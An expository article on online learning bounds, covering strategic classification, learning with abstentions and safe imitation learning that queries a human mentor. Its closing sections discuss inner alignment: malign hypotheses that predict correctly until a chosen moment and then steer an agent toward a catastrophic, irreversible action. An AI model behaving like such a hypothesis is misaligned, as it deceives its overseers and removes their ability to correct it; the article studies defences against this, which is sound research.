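Ahmadi and colleagues also tried having the experts vote according to the decisions they would reach after applicants had responded. Every expert would end up approving an applicant who starts at 0, so the new rule approves profile 0 and rejects the special profiles. The adversary then sends applicants who start at special profiles and do not deserve a loan. They switch to 0, and the bank approves them. Only the expert that approves an applicant's original profile would have made the same mistake, but the learner sees profile 0 and cannot tell which expert that is.

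### Lowering the threshold for a yes

Ahmadi and colleagues solve the problem with a biased vote. Let Δ be the largest number of other profiles that any applicant can switch to. The learner approves a profile if at least a fraction 1/(Δ + 2) of the surviving experts approve it.

If the learner wrongly approves an applicant, it removes every expert that approves the profile it saw. This removes at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the surviving experts. The perfect expert is not removed, because it must reject every profile that this applicant could reach.

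If the learner wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant had no approved profile within reach and so did not switch. Fewer than 1/(Δ + 2) of the survivors approve each of the at most Δ + 1 profiles that were available, counting the applicant's own. At least 1/(Δ + 2) of the survivors therefore approve none of them. These experts would have rejected the applicant too, so the learner removes them. Since every mistake removes at least this share of the pool,

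M ≤ (Δ + 2) ln N

If no applicant can switch profiles, Δ is 0 and the threshold is one half, as in ordinary halving. If each applicant can switch to at most ten others, the limit for 1,024 experts is 83 mistakes.

No deterministic learner can avoid the dependence on Δ. In the pool with 1,024 special profiles, the adversary can force Δ − 1 = 1,023 mistakes, because each mistake rules out at most one expert. If applicants could not switch, a learner would make at most one mistake in this pool. When the best expert makes k mistakes, a weighted version of the biased vote makes at most e(Δ + 2)(ln N + k) mistakes, where e is about 2.72.

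### Approving everyone at random

Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, give a bound that does not depend on Δ. In each round, their learner either approves everyone, with a small probability p, or announces the rule of a randomly chosen surviving expert. When it approves everyone, nobody has a reason to switch profiles, so it sees the applicant's original profile and can remove every expert that would have erred.

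Let δ be the share of survivors that would err in a given round. Following a random survivor leads to a mistake with probability δ. Approving everyone removes a share δ of the pool, which lowers ln S by at least δ. The expected number of mistakes from following survivors is therefore at most ((1 − p)/p) ln N, and approving everyone adds at most pT. With p = √(ln N / T), the total is at most

E[M] ≤ 2√(T ln N) − ln N

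For 1,024 experts and 10,000 rounds, this is about 520. In long games, the learner can instead follow one survivor's rule until it fails, and makes at most N − 1 mistakes this way. Hutton and colleagues also prove that in the worst case, the expected number of mistakes for any learner, randomized or not, is at least on the order of the smaller of N and √T.

When no expert is perfect, a regret of order √(T log N) is achievable, the same as Hedge under full feedback. The best earlier bound with a logarithmic dependence on N grew as T^(3/4). The improvement comes from also using rejections. Applicants switch profiles only to gain approval, so a rejected applicant must have shown their original profile.

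These results require the learner to reveal the rule it has drawn before the applicant responds. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), applicants cannot see the current rule, so they respond to past ones. Multiplicative weights can make an unlimited number of mistakes in this setting, even with only two experts, one of them perfect.

### The same pool in each setting

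The table gives the limits for 1,024 experts when one is perfect. For apple tasting and the randomized strategic learner, it uses the N − 1 bound where that is lower.

| Setting | Limit on mistakes | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full feedback | log2 N | 10 | 10 |
| Bandit feedback, ten answers | m ln(N/m) + m − 1 | 55 | 55 |
| Strategic inputs, Δ = 10 | (Δ + 2) ln N | 83 | 83 |
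| Strategic inputs, any Δ, randomized | 2√(T ln N) − ln N, on average | 520 | 1,023 |
| Apple tasting | 2√(T log2 N) + 2 | 634 | 1,023 |

A larger pool still adds relatively few mistakes. With a million experts and 10,000 rounds, the limit rises from 10 to 19 under full feedback, from 55 to 124 under bandit feedback with ten answers, and from 634 to 894 in apple tasting. But the N − 1 limit also rises to 999,999, so the apple tasting bound keeps growing with the length of the game for billions of rounds.

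## Saying "I don't know": trading mistakes for abstentions

In apple tasting, the learner must risk a mistake to see an answer. If it can instead say "I don't know" and then see the answer, it can learn from a pool with a perfect expert without making a mistake. But it may have to abstain N − 1 times, whereas halving makes at most log2 N mistakes. Allowing the learner one or two mistakes removes most of those abstentions.

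### The "knows what it knows" model

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, introduced a model of learning without mistakes, called KWIK after the initials of the title. Each round has three steps:

1. The adversary chooses a question.
2. The learner either predicts the answer or abstains.
3. If the learner abstained, it sees the right answer. If it predicted, it sees nothing, and a wrong prediction makes the whole run a failure.

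The aim is to limit the number of abstentions for every possible sequence of questions. The learner doesn't need feedback on its predictions, because it predicts only when it is certain of the answer.

Li and colleagues had in mind agents whose choices determine what they observe. In their example, an agent repeatedly travels to the same destination by one of three routes and learns the cost of each stretch of road by using it. The agent first takes a route that costs 13 and fits a plausible estimate to what it has seen. The estimate puts the other two routes at 14, so the agent never tries them and never discovers that one costs only 12. An agent that can tell which costs it does not know has a reason to try that route.

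*The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) compares abstaining to a general practitioner referring a patient with puzzling symptoms to a specialist. The referral takes time and money, but a wrong diagnosis could be catastrophic.

### The enumeration algorithm

Li and colleagues' enumeration algorithm keeps a list of surviving experts, as halving does, but predicts only when they are unanimous:

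1. If all the survivors give the same answer, the learner predicts that answer.
2. If they disagree, the learner abstains and sees the right answer.
3. It then removes every survivor that gave the other answer.

The perfect expert always stays on the list, so a unanimous answer is always right. When the survivors disagree, at least one is wrong. Each abstention therefore removes at least one expert, and the learner abstains at most N − 1 times.

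Li and colleagues give the example of a bar with n regular customers. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a second customer, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner doesn't know who these two people are and wants to predict whether a given group will fight. There are n(n − 1) hypotheses, one for each ordered pair of customers. With 20 customers, the owner abstains at most 379 times, even though more than a million groups could turn up. With halving, the owner would make at most eight mistakes.

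A learner that must avoid all mistakes has to abstain whenever two surviving experts disagree, because either of them could be the perfect expert and so any prediction could be wrong.

### When all N − 1 abstentions are necessary

The adversary can force N − 1 abstentions if it can always find a question on which exactly one survivor disagrees with the rest. Each time, it announces the majority's answer, which removes only that survivor.

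For example, with the sixteen hypotheses about the device that overheats, the adversary can ask whether the device works at temperature 1, then 2, and so on up to 15, and the answer is always yes. Each answer rules out one hypothesis, so the learner abstains 15 times.

For singletons, avoiding a single mistake can require many abstentions. Suppose the machine with one faulty part has 2^n parts, each labelled with a different string of n bits. The best mistake bound is still one, but a learner that is allowed no mistakes must abstain on every new part until it finds the faulty one or only one candidate is left. This can take 2^n − 1 abstentions, or 1,048,575 for n = 20.

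As Li and colleagues note, a learner that guesses whenever the enumeration algorithm would abstain makes no more mistakes than the algorithm makes abstentions.

Other pools need far fewer than N − 1 abstentions. Ten are enough for the 1,024 experts that predict the digits of ten-digit binary numbers. Even an infinite pool can need only a few. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, the learner predicts how far given points in a plane are from an unknown point. Each answer places the unknown point on a circle, and three circles are enough to locate it, so the learner abstains at most three times.

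When the vote is lopsided, a mistake by halving removes nearly all the surviving experts, whereas an abstention by enumeration may remove only a few. A learner that is still allowed a mistake should therefore predict when the vote is lopsided and abstain when it is close.

### Allowing one mistake

*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) turned this idea into an algorithm. The learner may make up to k' mistakes, tries to abstain as little as possible, and sees the right answer in every round. Balsubramani points out that this feedback is consistent with the original model, because a learner that makes no mistakes gains nothing from seeing answers it already knew.

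For k' = 1, the learner predicts the majority's answer if fewer than √N survivors are in the minority. Otherwise, it abstains.

Before the learner's first mistake, each abstention removes at least √N experts, whichever side is right, so the learner abstains at most √N times. The mistake leaves fewer than √N experts, because only the minority was right. The learner then switches to the enumeration algorithm, which abstains fewer than √N times. In total, the learner abstains fewer than 2√N times, or fewer than 64 times with 1,024 experts.

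The learner can do better by lowering the threshold as the pool shrinks. With 1,024 experts, it starts by predicting only when the minority has at most 44 members, and it lowers this threshold by one after each abstention. The first abstention then removes at least 45 experts, the second at least 44, and so on. If the learner makes a mistake after r abstentions, at most 44 − r experts survive, and it needs at most 43 − r more abstentions to avoid another. It therefore makes at most one mistake and abstains at most 43 times.

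### The egg-dropping puzzle

Sayedi and colleagues noticed that this problem resembles a well-known puzzle. You have two identical eggs and want to find the highest floor of a building from which an egg can fall without breaking. You may break both eggs. How many drops do you need?

With only one egg, you have to start at the bottom and try every floor in turn. With two eggs and 15 floors, five drops are enough. You drop the first egg from floors 5, 9, 12, 14 and 15 until it breaks, then use the second egg to test the floors in between, starting from the lowest. If the first egg breaks at floor 5, you need up to four more drops. If it breaks at floor 9, you have used two drops and need up to three more. The steps get shorter because each drop of the first egg leaves one fewer drop for the second. For n floors, you need about √(2n) drops.

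The building has sixteen possible highest safe floors, counting "none", just as the device has sixteen possible temperature limits. A learner that may make k' mistakes is in a similar position to someone with k' + 1 eggs, who can use up the first k' on large steps but has to be cautious with the last one.

The puzzle also leads to an exact formula. Each possible result of t drops is a record of which drops broke an egg, and at most k' + 1 of them can have done so. The number of different records is therefore at most C(t, ≤k' + 1), the number of ways to choose at most k' + 1 things out of t. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove the corresponding result for learners. For a pool of N hypotheses, an optimal learner's mistakes and abstentions together never exceed the largest t for which

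C(t, ≤k' + 1) ≤ N

If the hypotheses are thresholds, like those about the device, no deterministic learner can guarantee a smaller total. The same is true when the experts may give any advice, since they can copy the thresholds.

### The general bound

Sayedi and colleagues extend their rule to any k'. The learner abstains if the minority has more than N^(k'/(k' + 1)) members and otherwise follows the majority. After each mistake, it works out a new threshold from the number of survivors and the number of mistakes it has left. The number of abstentions is at most

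(k' + 1) × N^(1/(k' + 1))

The proof is by induction on k'. Before the first mistake, each abstention removes more than N^(k'/(k' + 1)) experts, so the learner abstains at most N^(1/(k' + 1)) times. The mistake leaves at most N^(k'/(k' + 1)) experts. With that many experts and k' − 1 mistakes left, the learner abstains at most k' × N^(1/(k' + 1)) more times by the induction hypothesis. Adding the two limits gives the bound.

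With 1,024 experts and two mistakes allowed, the threshold starts at about 102. The learner abstains at most ten times before its first mistake, and that mistake leaves at most 101 experts. The threshold then falls to about ten, and the process repeats with the remaining experts.

The table gives figures for N = 1,024.

| Mistakes allowed (k') | Upper bound on abstentions | Exact worst case for mistakes plus abstentions |
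|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| 1 | about 45 | 44 |
| 2 | about 30 | 18 |
| 4 | 20 | 11 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

The 45, 30 and 20 are upper bounds, and a good learner needs fewer abstentions. The 45 comes from the √(2N) estimate in the egg puzzle, and the 30 and 20 come from the general bound. The 1,023 is exact for thresholds and singletons. With ten mistakes allowed, the learner can use halving and never abstain. The last column uses Zhang and Chaudhuri's formula and applies to thresholds and arbitrary advice.

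Allowing one mistake saves nearly a thousand abstentions, and allowing a second saves about 26 more. By the same formula, a learner allowed five mistakes already has a worst-case total of ten mistakes and abstentions. It can therefore replace five of halving's ten possible mistakes with five abstentions.

### Pools too large to count

The threshold rule requires counting the votes, which is impractical if the pool is very large. Sayedi and colleagues therefore designed faster algorithms for particular pools. Suppose an alarm is wired to some of n sensors and sounds if at least one of the connected sensors is on. The learner doesn't know which sensors are connected, so there are 2^n hypotheses.

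The learner keeps a list of undecided sensors. If a sensor that it knows to be connected is on, it predicts that the alarm will sound. If every sensor that is on is known to be unconnected, it predicts silence. Otherwise, at least one undecided sensor is on:

- If two or more undecided sensors are on, the learner predicts that the alarm will sound. If it is wrong, none of these sensors is connected, so the mistake settles at least two sensors.
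- If exactly one is on, the learner abstains, and the answer shows whether that sensor is connected.

Each mistake settles at least two sensors and each abstention settles one, so a learner that makes M mistakes abstains at most n − 2M times. With 20 sensors, it makes at most ten mistakes, and its mistakes and abstentions total at most 20. A learner that cannot abstain may make 20 mistakes. The learner that abstains has a better worst case whenever an abstention is penalized less than a mistake.

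*Learning Disjunctions* (Demaine and Zadimoghaddam, 2013) shows that, for any fixed fraction ε, a learner can make at most εn mistakes on this problem with a number of abstentions proportional to n. But it also shows that if the number of mistakes has to grow more slowly than n/log n, the number of abstentions grows faster than any polynomial in n.

### The extended Littlestone dimension

Formulas based on N can greatly overestimate the abstentions needed for a particular pool. For singletons, a learner allowed one mistake never needs to abstain, however large N is. Li and colleagues asked whether some kind of dimension could give the right number of abstentions for each pool. Zhang and Chaudhuri found one for yes-or-no questions by adding abstentions to Littlestone's mistake trees.

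An extended tree has a third edge below each question, representing the answer the adversary gives if the learner abstains. This edge leads to the same place as one of the two ordinary edges. The adversary looks for a tree in which every path with at most k' mistakes is long. The extended Littlestone dimension EL(V, k') of a set V of hypotheses is the largest m for which there is a tree where all such paths have length at least m.

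For a finite set, it can also be calculated from smaller sets. As before, V_y(x) contains the members of V that give answer y to question x. If V has one member, its dimension is 0. Otherwise

EL(V, 0) = 1 + max over x, y of EL(V_y(x), 0)

and, when k' is at least 1,

EL(V, k') = 1 + max over x, y of min( EL(V_y(x), k'), EL(V_(1−y)(x), k' − 1) )

Here x ranges over the questions on which the hypotheses disagree, and y is the answer the adversary plans to give if the learner abstains. The minimum reflects the learner's choice between abstaining and predicting y. If it abstains, the hypotheses that answer y remain, and it keeps its full allowance of mistakes. If it predicts y, the adversary answers 1 − y, so the other hypotheses remain and the learner is allowed one fewer mistake. Predicting 1 − y never helps, because the adversary then answers y, which leaves the same hypotheses as abstaining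 but uses up a mistake.

With the sixteen temperature limits and one mistake allowed, the dimension is 5. The adversary first asks whether the device works at temperature 5. Eleven hypotheses say yes and five say no. If the learner predicts yes, the adversary answers no. The learner then has no mistakes left, and the adversary can force four abstentions with the remaining five hypotheses. If the learner abstains, the adversary answers yes and asks about temperature 9, then 12, 14 and 15, the same numbers as the floors in the egg puzzle. Whatever the learner does, its mistakes and abstentions total at least five.

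Zhang and Chaudhuri's optimal algorithm uses the dimension to choose between predicting and abstaining. When the survivors V disagree about question x and the learner has k' mistakes left, with k' at least 1, it compares three numbers:

- for predicting 0: EL(V_1(x), k' − 1)
- for predicting 1: EL(V_0(x), k' − 1)
- for abstaining: the larger of EL(V_0(x), k') and EL(V_1(x), k')

Each number is the worst-case total for the remaining rounds if the learner's choice leads to a mistake or an abstention now. The learner picks the option with the smallest number. Once it is allowed no more mistakes, it abstains whenever the surviving experts disagree, as the enumeration algorithm does.

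This learner's mistakes and abstentions never total more than EL(V, k'), and no deterministic learner with the same allowance can guarantee a smaller total. If the allowance equals the ordinary Littlestone dimension L, the extended dimension is also L, and a larger allowance doesn't lower it further.

With an infinite pool, allowing one more mistake can reduce the number of abstentions from unlimited to zero. Suppose a machine has infinitely many parts, of which at most three are faulty. A learner allowed three mistakes never has to abstain, because it can predict that every part is sound unless it has already seen that the part is faulty. If it is allowed only two mistakes, the adversary can force it to abstain any number of times.

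### When the best expert makes mistakes

Abstaining is much less effective when no expert is perfect. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that if the best expert may make up to k mistakes, then for some finite pools of experts, any learner that limits its number of abstentions can be forced to make at least k mistakes.

A single expert is enough to show this. Suppose the expert always predicts 1 and may be wrong up to k times, while the learner may make only k' mistakes, where k' is smaller than k. Whenever the learner predicts, the adversary makes it wrong. Whenever the learner abstains, the adversary makes the expert right. Once the learner has made k' mistakes, the expert has been wrong at most k' times and may be wrong again, so the learner has to abstain in every round from then on. If k = 5 and the learner may make only four mistakes, even a million correct predictions by the expert don't help,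 because its fifth error may still be to come.

Randomizing doesn't remove this limit. If the learner keeps its expected number of mistakes below k by a fixed margin, the adversary can still make the learner's expected number of abstentions arbitrarily large. For some infinite pools with Littlestone dimension L, a deterministic learner that limits its abstentions may have to make k + L mistakes.

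If the learner may make at least as many mistakes as the best expert, a finite pool again gives a finite bound. Its mistakes and abstentions total at most

e(k' + 1) × N^(1/(k' + 1 − k))

With 1,024 experts and k = 5, the bound on abstentions is 16,701 for a learner allowed five mistakes, 608 for one allowed six, and 94 for one allowed ten. A learner allowed 26 mistakes can use binomial weights and never abstain.

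Abstaining can therefore prevent mistakes while the learner identifies which expert to follow, but not those caused by that expert's unpredictable errors.

### Putting a price on abstentions

Instead of limiting its mistakes, a learner can treat each abstention as a fraction c of a mistake and try to keep the total cost low. Neu and Zhivotovskiy (2020), in *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention*, show that even a price just below one half makes a large difference. The learner's expected regret, counting abstentions at price c, is then of order

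log N / (1 − 2c)

and no learner can do better than this order. The bound doesn't depend on the number of rounds T, whereas the best regret without abstentions grows as √(T log N).

Coin-toss answers show why the price of one half matters. The luckiest of N guessing experts then makes about √(T ln N / 2) fewer than T/2 mistakes, as before. A learner that always abstains pays cT, so its regret is about

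√(T ln N / 2) − (1/2 − c)T

The second term eventually outgrows the first. With 1,024 experts and c = 0.49, the regret peaks at about 87 after roughly 8,700 rounds and then falls. At c = 1/2, abstaining incurs the same loss as guessing, and the regret keeps growing.

This result doesn't contradict Zhang and Chaudhuri's lower bound, which limits mistakes and not regret.

Sometimes the learner doesn't see the answer when it abstains. A voice assistant that replies "I don't understand" never finds out whether its best guess would have been right. Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning with Abstentions*, study this case with experts that may also abstain. Their learner's regret is at most √(2(c² + 1)T ln N). For 1,024 experts, 10,000 rounds and c = 0.3, this bound is 388, compared with 372 for Hedge under full feedback.

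Hidden answers are a much bigger problem for a learner that must make no mistakes. It has to abstain whenever its surviving experts disagree about a question, and if it isn't told the answer afterward, it will have to abstain every time that question comes up. The N − 1 bound on abstentions therefore holds only if the learner is told the answer after it abstains.

### Free abstentions on planted questions

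If the device's temperature limit can be any real number between 0 and 15, the Littlestone dimension is infinite, and allowing the learner a fixed number of mistakes doesn't limit how often it must abstain. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) avoids this problem by weakening the adversary. Genuine questions are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and the adversary can insert any number of others. The learner can't tell which questions were inserted, but it isn't penalized for abstaining on them. All the revealed answers are correct.

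The device becomes easy to learn under these rules. The learner abstains only when a temperature lies between the highest one known to work and the lowest one known to fail. The t-th genuine temperature can fall in this gap only if it is the highest working or lowest failing temperature among the first t genuine ones. The probability of this is at most 2/t. Inserted questions can only narrow the gap. Over 10,000 genuine rounds, the learner makes no mistakes and abstains fewer than 20 times on average.

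Other pools still force a trade-off between mistakes and abstentions, even some with a Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of 1, the same as thresholds. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, construct such a pool. For any α between 0 and 1, the adversary can force any learner, in expectation, either to make at least T^α/32 mistakes or to abstain on at least T^(1 − α)/2 genuine questions. An algorithm from the 2023 paper matches these bounds for every pool of dimension 1, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

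For pools of any finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, Yu and Blanchard give an algorithm that doesn't need to know the distribution of the genuine questions. If the adversary plans its insertions in advance, the learner can keep both its mistakes and its abstentions on genuine questions to about T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the dimension. It is still an open question whether similar guarantees are possible for all such pools when the adversary reacts to the learner.

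## When one error is fatal: how many questions a pool with one true hypothesis requires

The log2 N bound limits how many mistakes the halving algorithm makes, but not when they happen or how much harm they do. If one mistake can be fatal, a learner that may make any is not safe. It can avoid mistakes by asking a mentor what to do whenever its hypotheses disagree, but with N hypotheses it may then have to ask about N times instead of log2 N times. Fewer queries are enough if the hypotheses that could cause a disaster have little prior weight, but AI safety researchers disagree about whether they do.

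### What a mistake bound leaves out

A mistake bound counts every wrong prediction equally. Suppose instead that a mistake in round t causes a loss c_t. If the learner makes at most M mistakes, we know only that its total loss is at most the sum of the M largest values of c_t. With 1,024 experts and a loss of $1 for every mistake, halving loses at most $10. If a mistake in one round costs $1 billion instead, the limit rises to $1,000,000,009, although the learner still makes at most ten mistakes.

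Regret bounds have the same gap. The bound for Hedge assumes that no loss is greater than 1. If losses can be as large as B, the bound is B times as large, and if they have no upper limit, there is no bound.

When the surviving experts disagree, either side may be wrong, so a learner that has to predict risks an error even if it knows the round is dangerous. To be safe, it needs another option, such as querying a mentor.

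### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an agent that learns to imitate a human demonstrator. The demonstrator is also the mentor, and the agent can query them in any round. Earlier theorems about imitation assumed that the environment restarts. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption, so one mistake can change everything that follows. They give the example of a sales representative who emails clients and cannot restart a relationship after a bad message.

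The experts in this pool are models of the demonstrator. People do not always act the same way in the same situation, so each model gives a probability for every possible action. An unexpected action usually lowers a model's weight without ruling the model out. In each round, the agent takes these steps:

1. It works out each model's current weight. This is the prior weight multiplied by the probabilities that the model gave to the demonstrator's choices so far, rescaled so that all the weights sum to one.
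2. It ranks the models by weight and selects a top set. A model belongs to this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives.
4. It takes each action with this lowest probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the agent queries the demonstrator, who then chooses the action.

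Suppose the top set contains two models and there are two possible actions. One model gives the actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other gives 0.4 and 0.6. The agent takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, which is 0.4 for the first and 0.3 for the second, and queries with the remaining probability of 0.3. If each model is certain of a different action, both of the lower probabilities are zero and the agent always queries. With deterministic models, the method is therefore the enumeration algorithm applied to the top set, with queries in place of abstentions.

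As long as the true model is in the top set, the agent never chooses an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. If the demonstrator would never take some action, the true model gives it a probability of zero, so the agent won't take it even if every other model gives it a high probability.

Cohen and colleagues tried the method on a simulated travel agency. For each of three clients, the demonstrator chooses four yes-or-no features of a restaurant, such as whether it has a Michelin star. The chance of a yes for each feature is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. With twelve such chances to learn, there are 3^12 = 531,441 possible models. A client quits once the choices clearly do not fit the client's tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 rounds, the agent made 487 queries on average and no client quit. About 12,300 rounds in each run involved a request, so the agent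 handled roughly 96% of them by itself.

### What the imitator's guarantees require

The main assumption is that the pool contains the true model with a prior weight w greater than zero. This is the imitation learner's version of the perfect-expert assumption. The pool may be infinite. For example, it could contain every program that runs within some time limit.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays in the top set forever with a probability of at least

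1 − α/w

With 1,024 equally weighted models, w is 1/1,024, so the designers need an α of about 0.00001 for a probability of 99%. They have to estimate w because they don't know which model is true, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general method for doing so.

Too large an α can be fatal. In February 2021, Cohen announced the paper in a post called *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Inner alignment is the problem that a learning process may select a model with aims of its own. One commenter imagined ten billion equally weighted models and an α of 1/10,000. The top set then holds only 10,000 models, and the chance that the true one is among them is one in a million. The false models all predict correctly until the demonstrator is distracted, and then they all predict the same action, which kills the demonstrator. The agent takes the action because it sees no disagreement. After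 that, no one can answer its queries and correct it.

With a small enough α the agent is safe from this, but a small α makes for more queries. Let θ_t be the probability that the agent queries in round t, and let |A| be the number of possible actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that

E[Σ θ_t³] ≤ |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³

Since the sum is finite, the probability of a query must approach zero, but the total number of queries can be infinite. For example, a query probability of 1/√t satisfies a bound of this kind and gives about 200 queries in the first 10,000 rounds and 2,000 in the first million.

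The bound is very loose. For 1,024 equally weighted deterministic models, two actions and α = w/100, it allows about 5 × 10^19 queries, but the agent makes at most 1,023, since each query removes at least one model. The bound grows as the fourth power of 1/w because α has to be smaller than w, so doubling the pool multiplies it by about sixteen. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence on w a weakness and do not know whether it can be improved.

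The paper's last theorem is about rare events. In the example with two models, suppose the first is true. The demonstrator then takes the second action with probability 0.3. The agent takes it by itself with probability 0.3 and lets the demonstrator take it with probability 0.3 × 0.3, for a total of 0.39. Such excesses can add up over many rounds, but the theorem gives an upper bound on an event's probability under the agent, and this bound approaches zero as the event's probability under the demonstrator does.

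The theorem requires no assumption about the size of losses, so it is relevant to irreversible errors. Cohen and colleagues argue that people already keep devastating events very unlikely, so a rise from one in a billion to 1% should worry us much more than a rise from 1% to 2%.

But the limit falls extremely slowly. Even over a single round, for the same 1,024 models, it drops below 1 only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is less than 10^(−1,000,000). In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen was 75% confident that a related weakness, the bound's dependence on w, came from the method of proof rather than the algorithm.

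### One fatal decision among N

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied to Cohen's post with an example in which any safe learner needs many queries. There are N hypotheses about what the demonstrator would do, one of them true, and N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. On one decision, all N − 1 false hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a different false hypothesis is wrong and all the rest are right. The learner does not know in advance which decision all the false hypotheses get wrong.

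The table shows the case N = 4 when hypothesis 2 is true. A is the action that most of the hypotheses recommend.

| Decision | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Hypothesis 4 | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | A | B | A | A | B |
| 3 | A | A | B | A | A |
| 4 | A | A | A | B | A |

On every decision, one hypothesis disagrees with all the others. A learner that uses halving follows the majority. It is right on decision 1 and removes hypothesis 1. On decision 2, it follows hypotheses 3 and 4 and makes a mistake. As with the machine that has one faulty part, halving never makes more than one mistake in such a pool, however large N is. This is an excellent mistake bound, but here a single mistake is fatal.

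If the enumeration algorithm queries instead of abstaining, it is safe but needs N − 1 queries in the worst case. If every hypothesis is equally likely to be true, it needs about 512 queries on average for N = 1,024, because the answer on the fatal decision removes all the remaining false hypotheses at once.

No better choice of queries can avoid this. Until the fatal decision arrives, the learner's observations are the same whichever hypothesis is true, so it has no basis for choosing which decisions to skip. If it skips s of the first N − 1 decisions and follows the majority on them, its chance of a fatal mistake is s/N. With 1,024 hypotheses and ten queries, that chance is about 99%. To keep it below 1%, the learner can skip no more than ten decisions. It can do better only with information beyond the hypotheses' predictions, such as how similar one decision is to another.

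Christiano concluded that the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to 1/w, where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. For a detailed model of a human, Christiano thought w was probably less than 2^(−10^14). A learner would need about 10^14 queries if the number grew with the logarithm of 1/w. If it grew in proportion to 1/w, the number of queries would have about 30 trillion digits.

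### Cohen's reply: a long logarithmic phase

Cohen agreed that the worst case is at least this bad and added that the proven bound is even worse, but thought a pool like Christiano's was implausible at the start of learning. Suppose the agent first observes an ordinary paragraph of text. At least half of the models with more prior weight than the true one would probably have predicted some other paragraph. As long as each observation removes half of the remaining models with more weight than the true one, the number of queries grows only with log2(1/w), as in the halving algorithm.

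Cohen and colleagues similarly argue that if the agent first watches the demonstrator for a while, the true model's weight usually grows exponentially. It grows slowly only if nearly all the models agree with the true one at nearly every step.

This phase might end once the only rivals left to the true hypothesis are malign ones. A malign hypothesis predicts as well as the true one until a chosen moment, when a false prediction would serve the aims of some agent that the hypothesis describes. By then, Cohen argued, the true hypothesis no longer has a tiny weight like 2^(−10^14). Its weight is roughly its prior weight divided by that of the malign hypotheses. Cohen did not think it would be very bad if the number of queries were proportional to the inverse of that ratio.

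Cohen also expected many malign hypotheses to err at the same time, because some moments are much better than others for influencing the world. A single query would then remove them all. Spreading the errors out would take more of the demonstrator's time, but a hypothesis that errs early gains nothing from that, since the query removes it.

### Christiano's answer

Christiano replied that if the argument depends on a logarithmic phase, a theorem should cover what happens afterward, because safety depends on it. Any competent malign hypothesis would err very rarely, so the phase must end if malign hypotheses exist.

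Christiano also doubted that the ratio of weights would be manageable. If a model takes a trillion bits to write down, a malign version could easily be 100 bits shorter than the intended one, a difference of one part in ten billion. If each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior weight, the malign version would have 2^100 times the prior weight of the intended one.

Cohen objected that one very heavy malign hypothesis is no harder to remove than a light one, since either takes a single query. Christiano answered that there would be many malign hypotheses, because someone could add meaningless bits to the short malign program in about 2^100 ways without making it longer than the true one. Cohen accepted this point.

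They also disagreed about timing. Christiano argued that if a learner can make a billion queries and faces a billion competent malign hypotheses, it must expect at least as much harm as a false prediction would cause at the billionth-best opportunity. Otherwise, some hypothesis has missed a better opportunity. Cohen replied that this gets the order wrong. The hypotheses make their predictions first, and the learner queries whenever they disagree. While the true model is in the top set, no false prediction can lead to an action the demonstrator would never take.

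Cohen's reply seems right about safety if α is small enough and the demonstrator always answers, but it doesn't reduce the number of queries. A billion malign hypotheses that err at different times still require a billion answers, and the designers may raise α or stop answering before then. Cohen cared more about the long-run share of rounds that need a query, so he would count even a long delay before a malign prediction as a partial success.

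### Kosoy's rule

Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, proposed a rule that separates malign hypotheses from ordinary wrong ones. It needs two numbers, δ and ε. The true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ, so the learner starts by discarding every hypothesis with a lower weight. The malign hypotheses have a combined prior weight of at most ε, but the learner does not know which ones they are.

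For the simplest case, Kosoy assumed deterministic hypotheses and two possible actions, 0 and 1. Let p_0 and p_1 be the total prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that recommend each action.

- If p_0 > p_1 + ε, or if no survivor recommends 1, the learner chooses 0.
- If p_1 > p_0 + ε, or if no survivor recommends 0, it chooses 1.
- Otherwise, it queries the mentor and removes every hypothesis that was wrong.

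Suppose action 0 leads by more than ε. Even if every malign hypothesis recommends 0, removing their weight leaves p_0 − ε, which is still greater than p_1. The learner therefore takes the action the other hypotheses would have chosen. When the lead is ε or less, malign hypotheses could decide the vote, so the learner asks.

In Christiano's example, all the false hypotheses are potentially malign. With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, ε is 1,023/1,024, and the majority never leads by that much when any hypothesis disagrees. The rule therefore correctly queries at every disagreement.

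### Counting the queries

Let W be the total weight of the survivors, which is 1 at the start. When the learner queries, the two sides differ by at most ε, so the heavier side has a weight of at most

(W + ε)/2

Only one side survives, so this limit also applies to the new total. Each query therefore at least halves the amount by which W exceeds ε. After about log2(1/ε) queries, that excess is at most ε, so W is at most 2ε.

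After that, each query still removes at least one hypothesis, with a weight of at least δ. The true hypothesis always remains, so at most 2ε/δ − 1 more queries are possible. In total,

queries ≤ log2(1/ε) + 2ε/δ − 1

with the logarithm rounded up. Kosoy gave the result without constant factors, as roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

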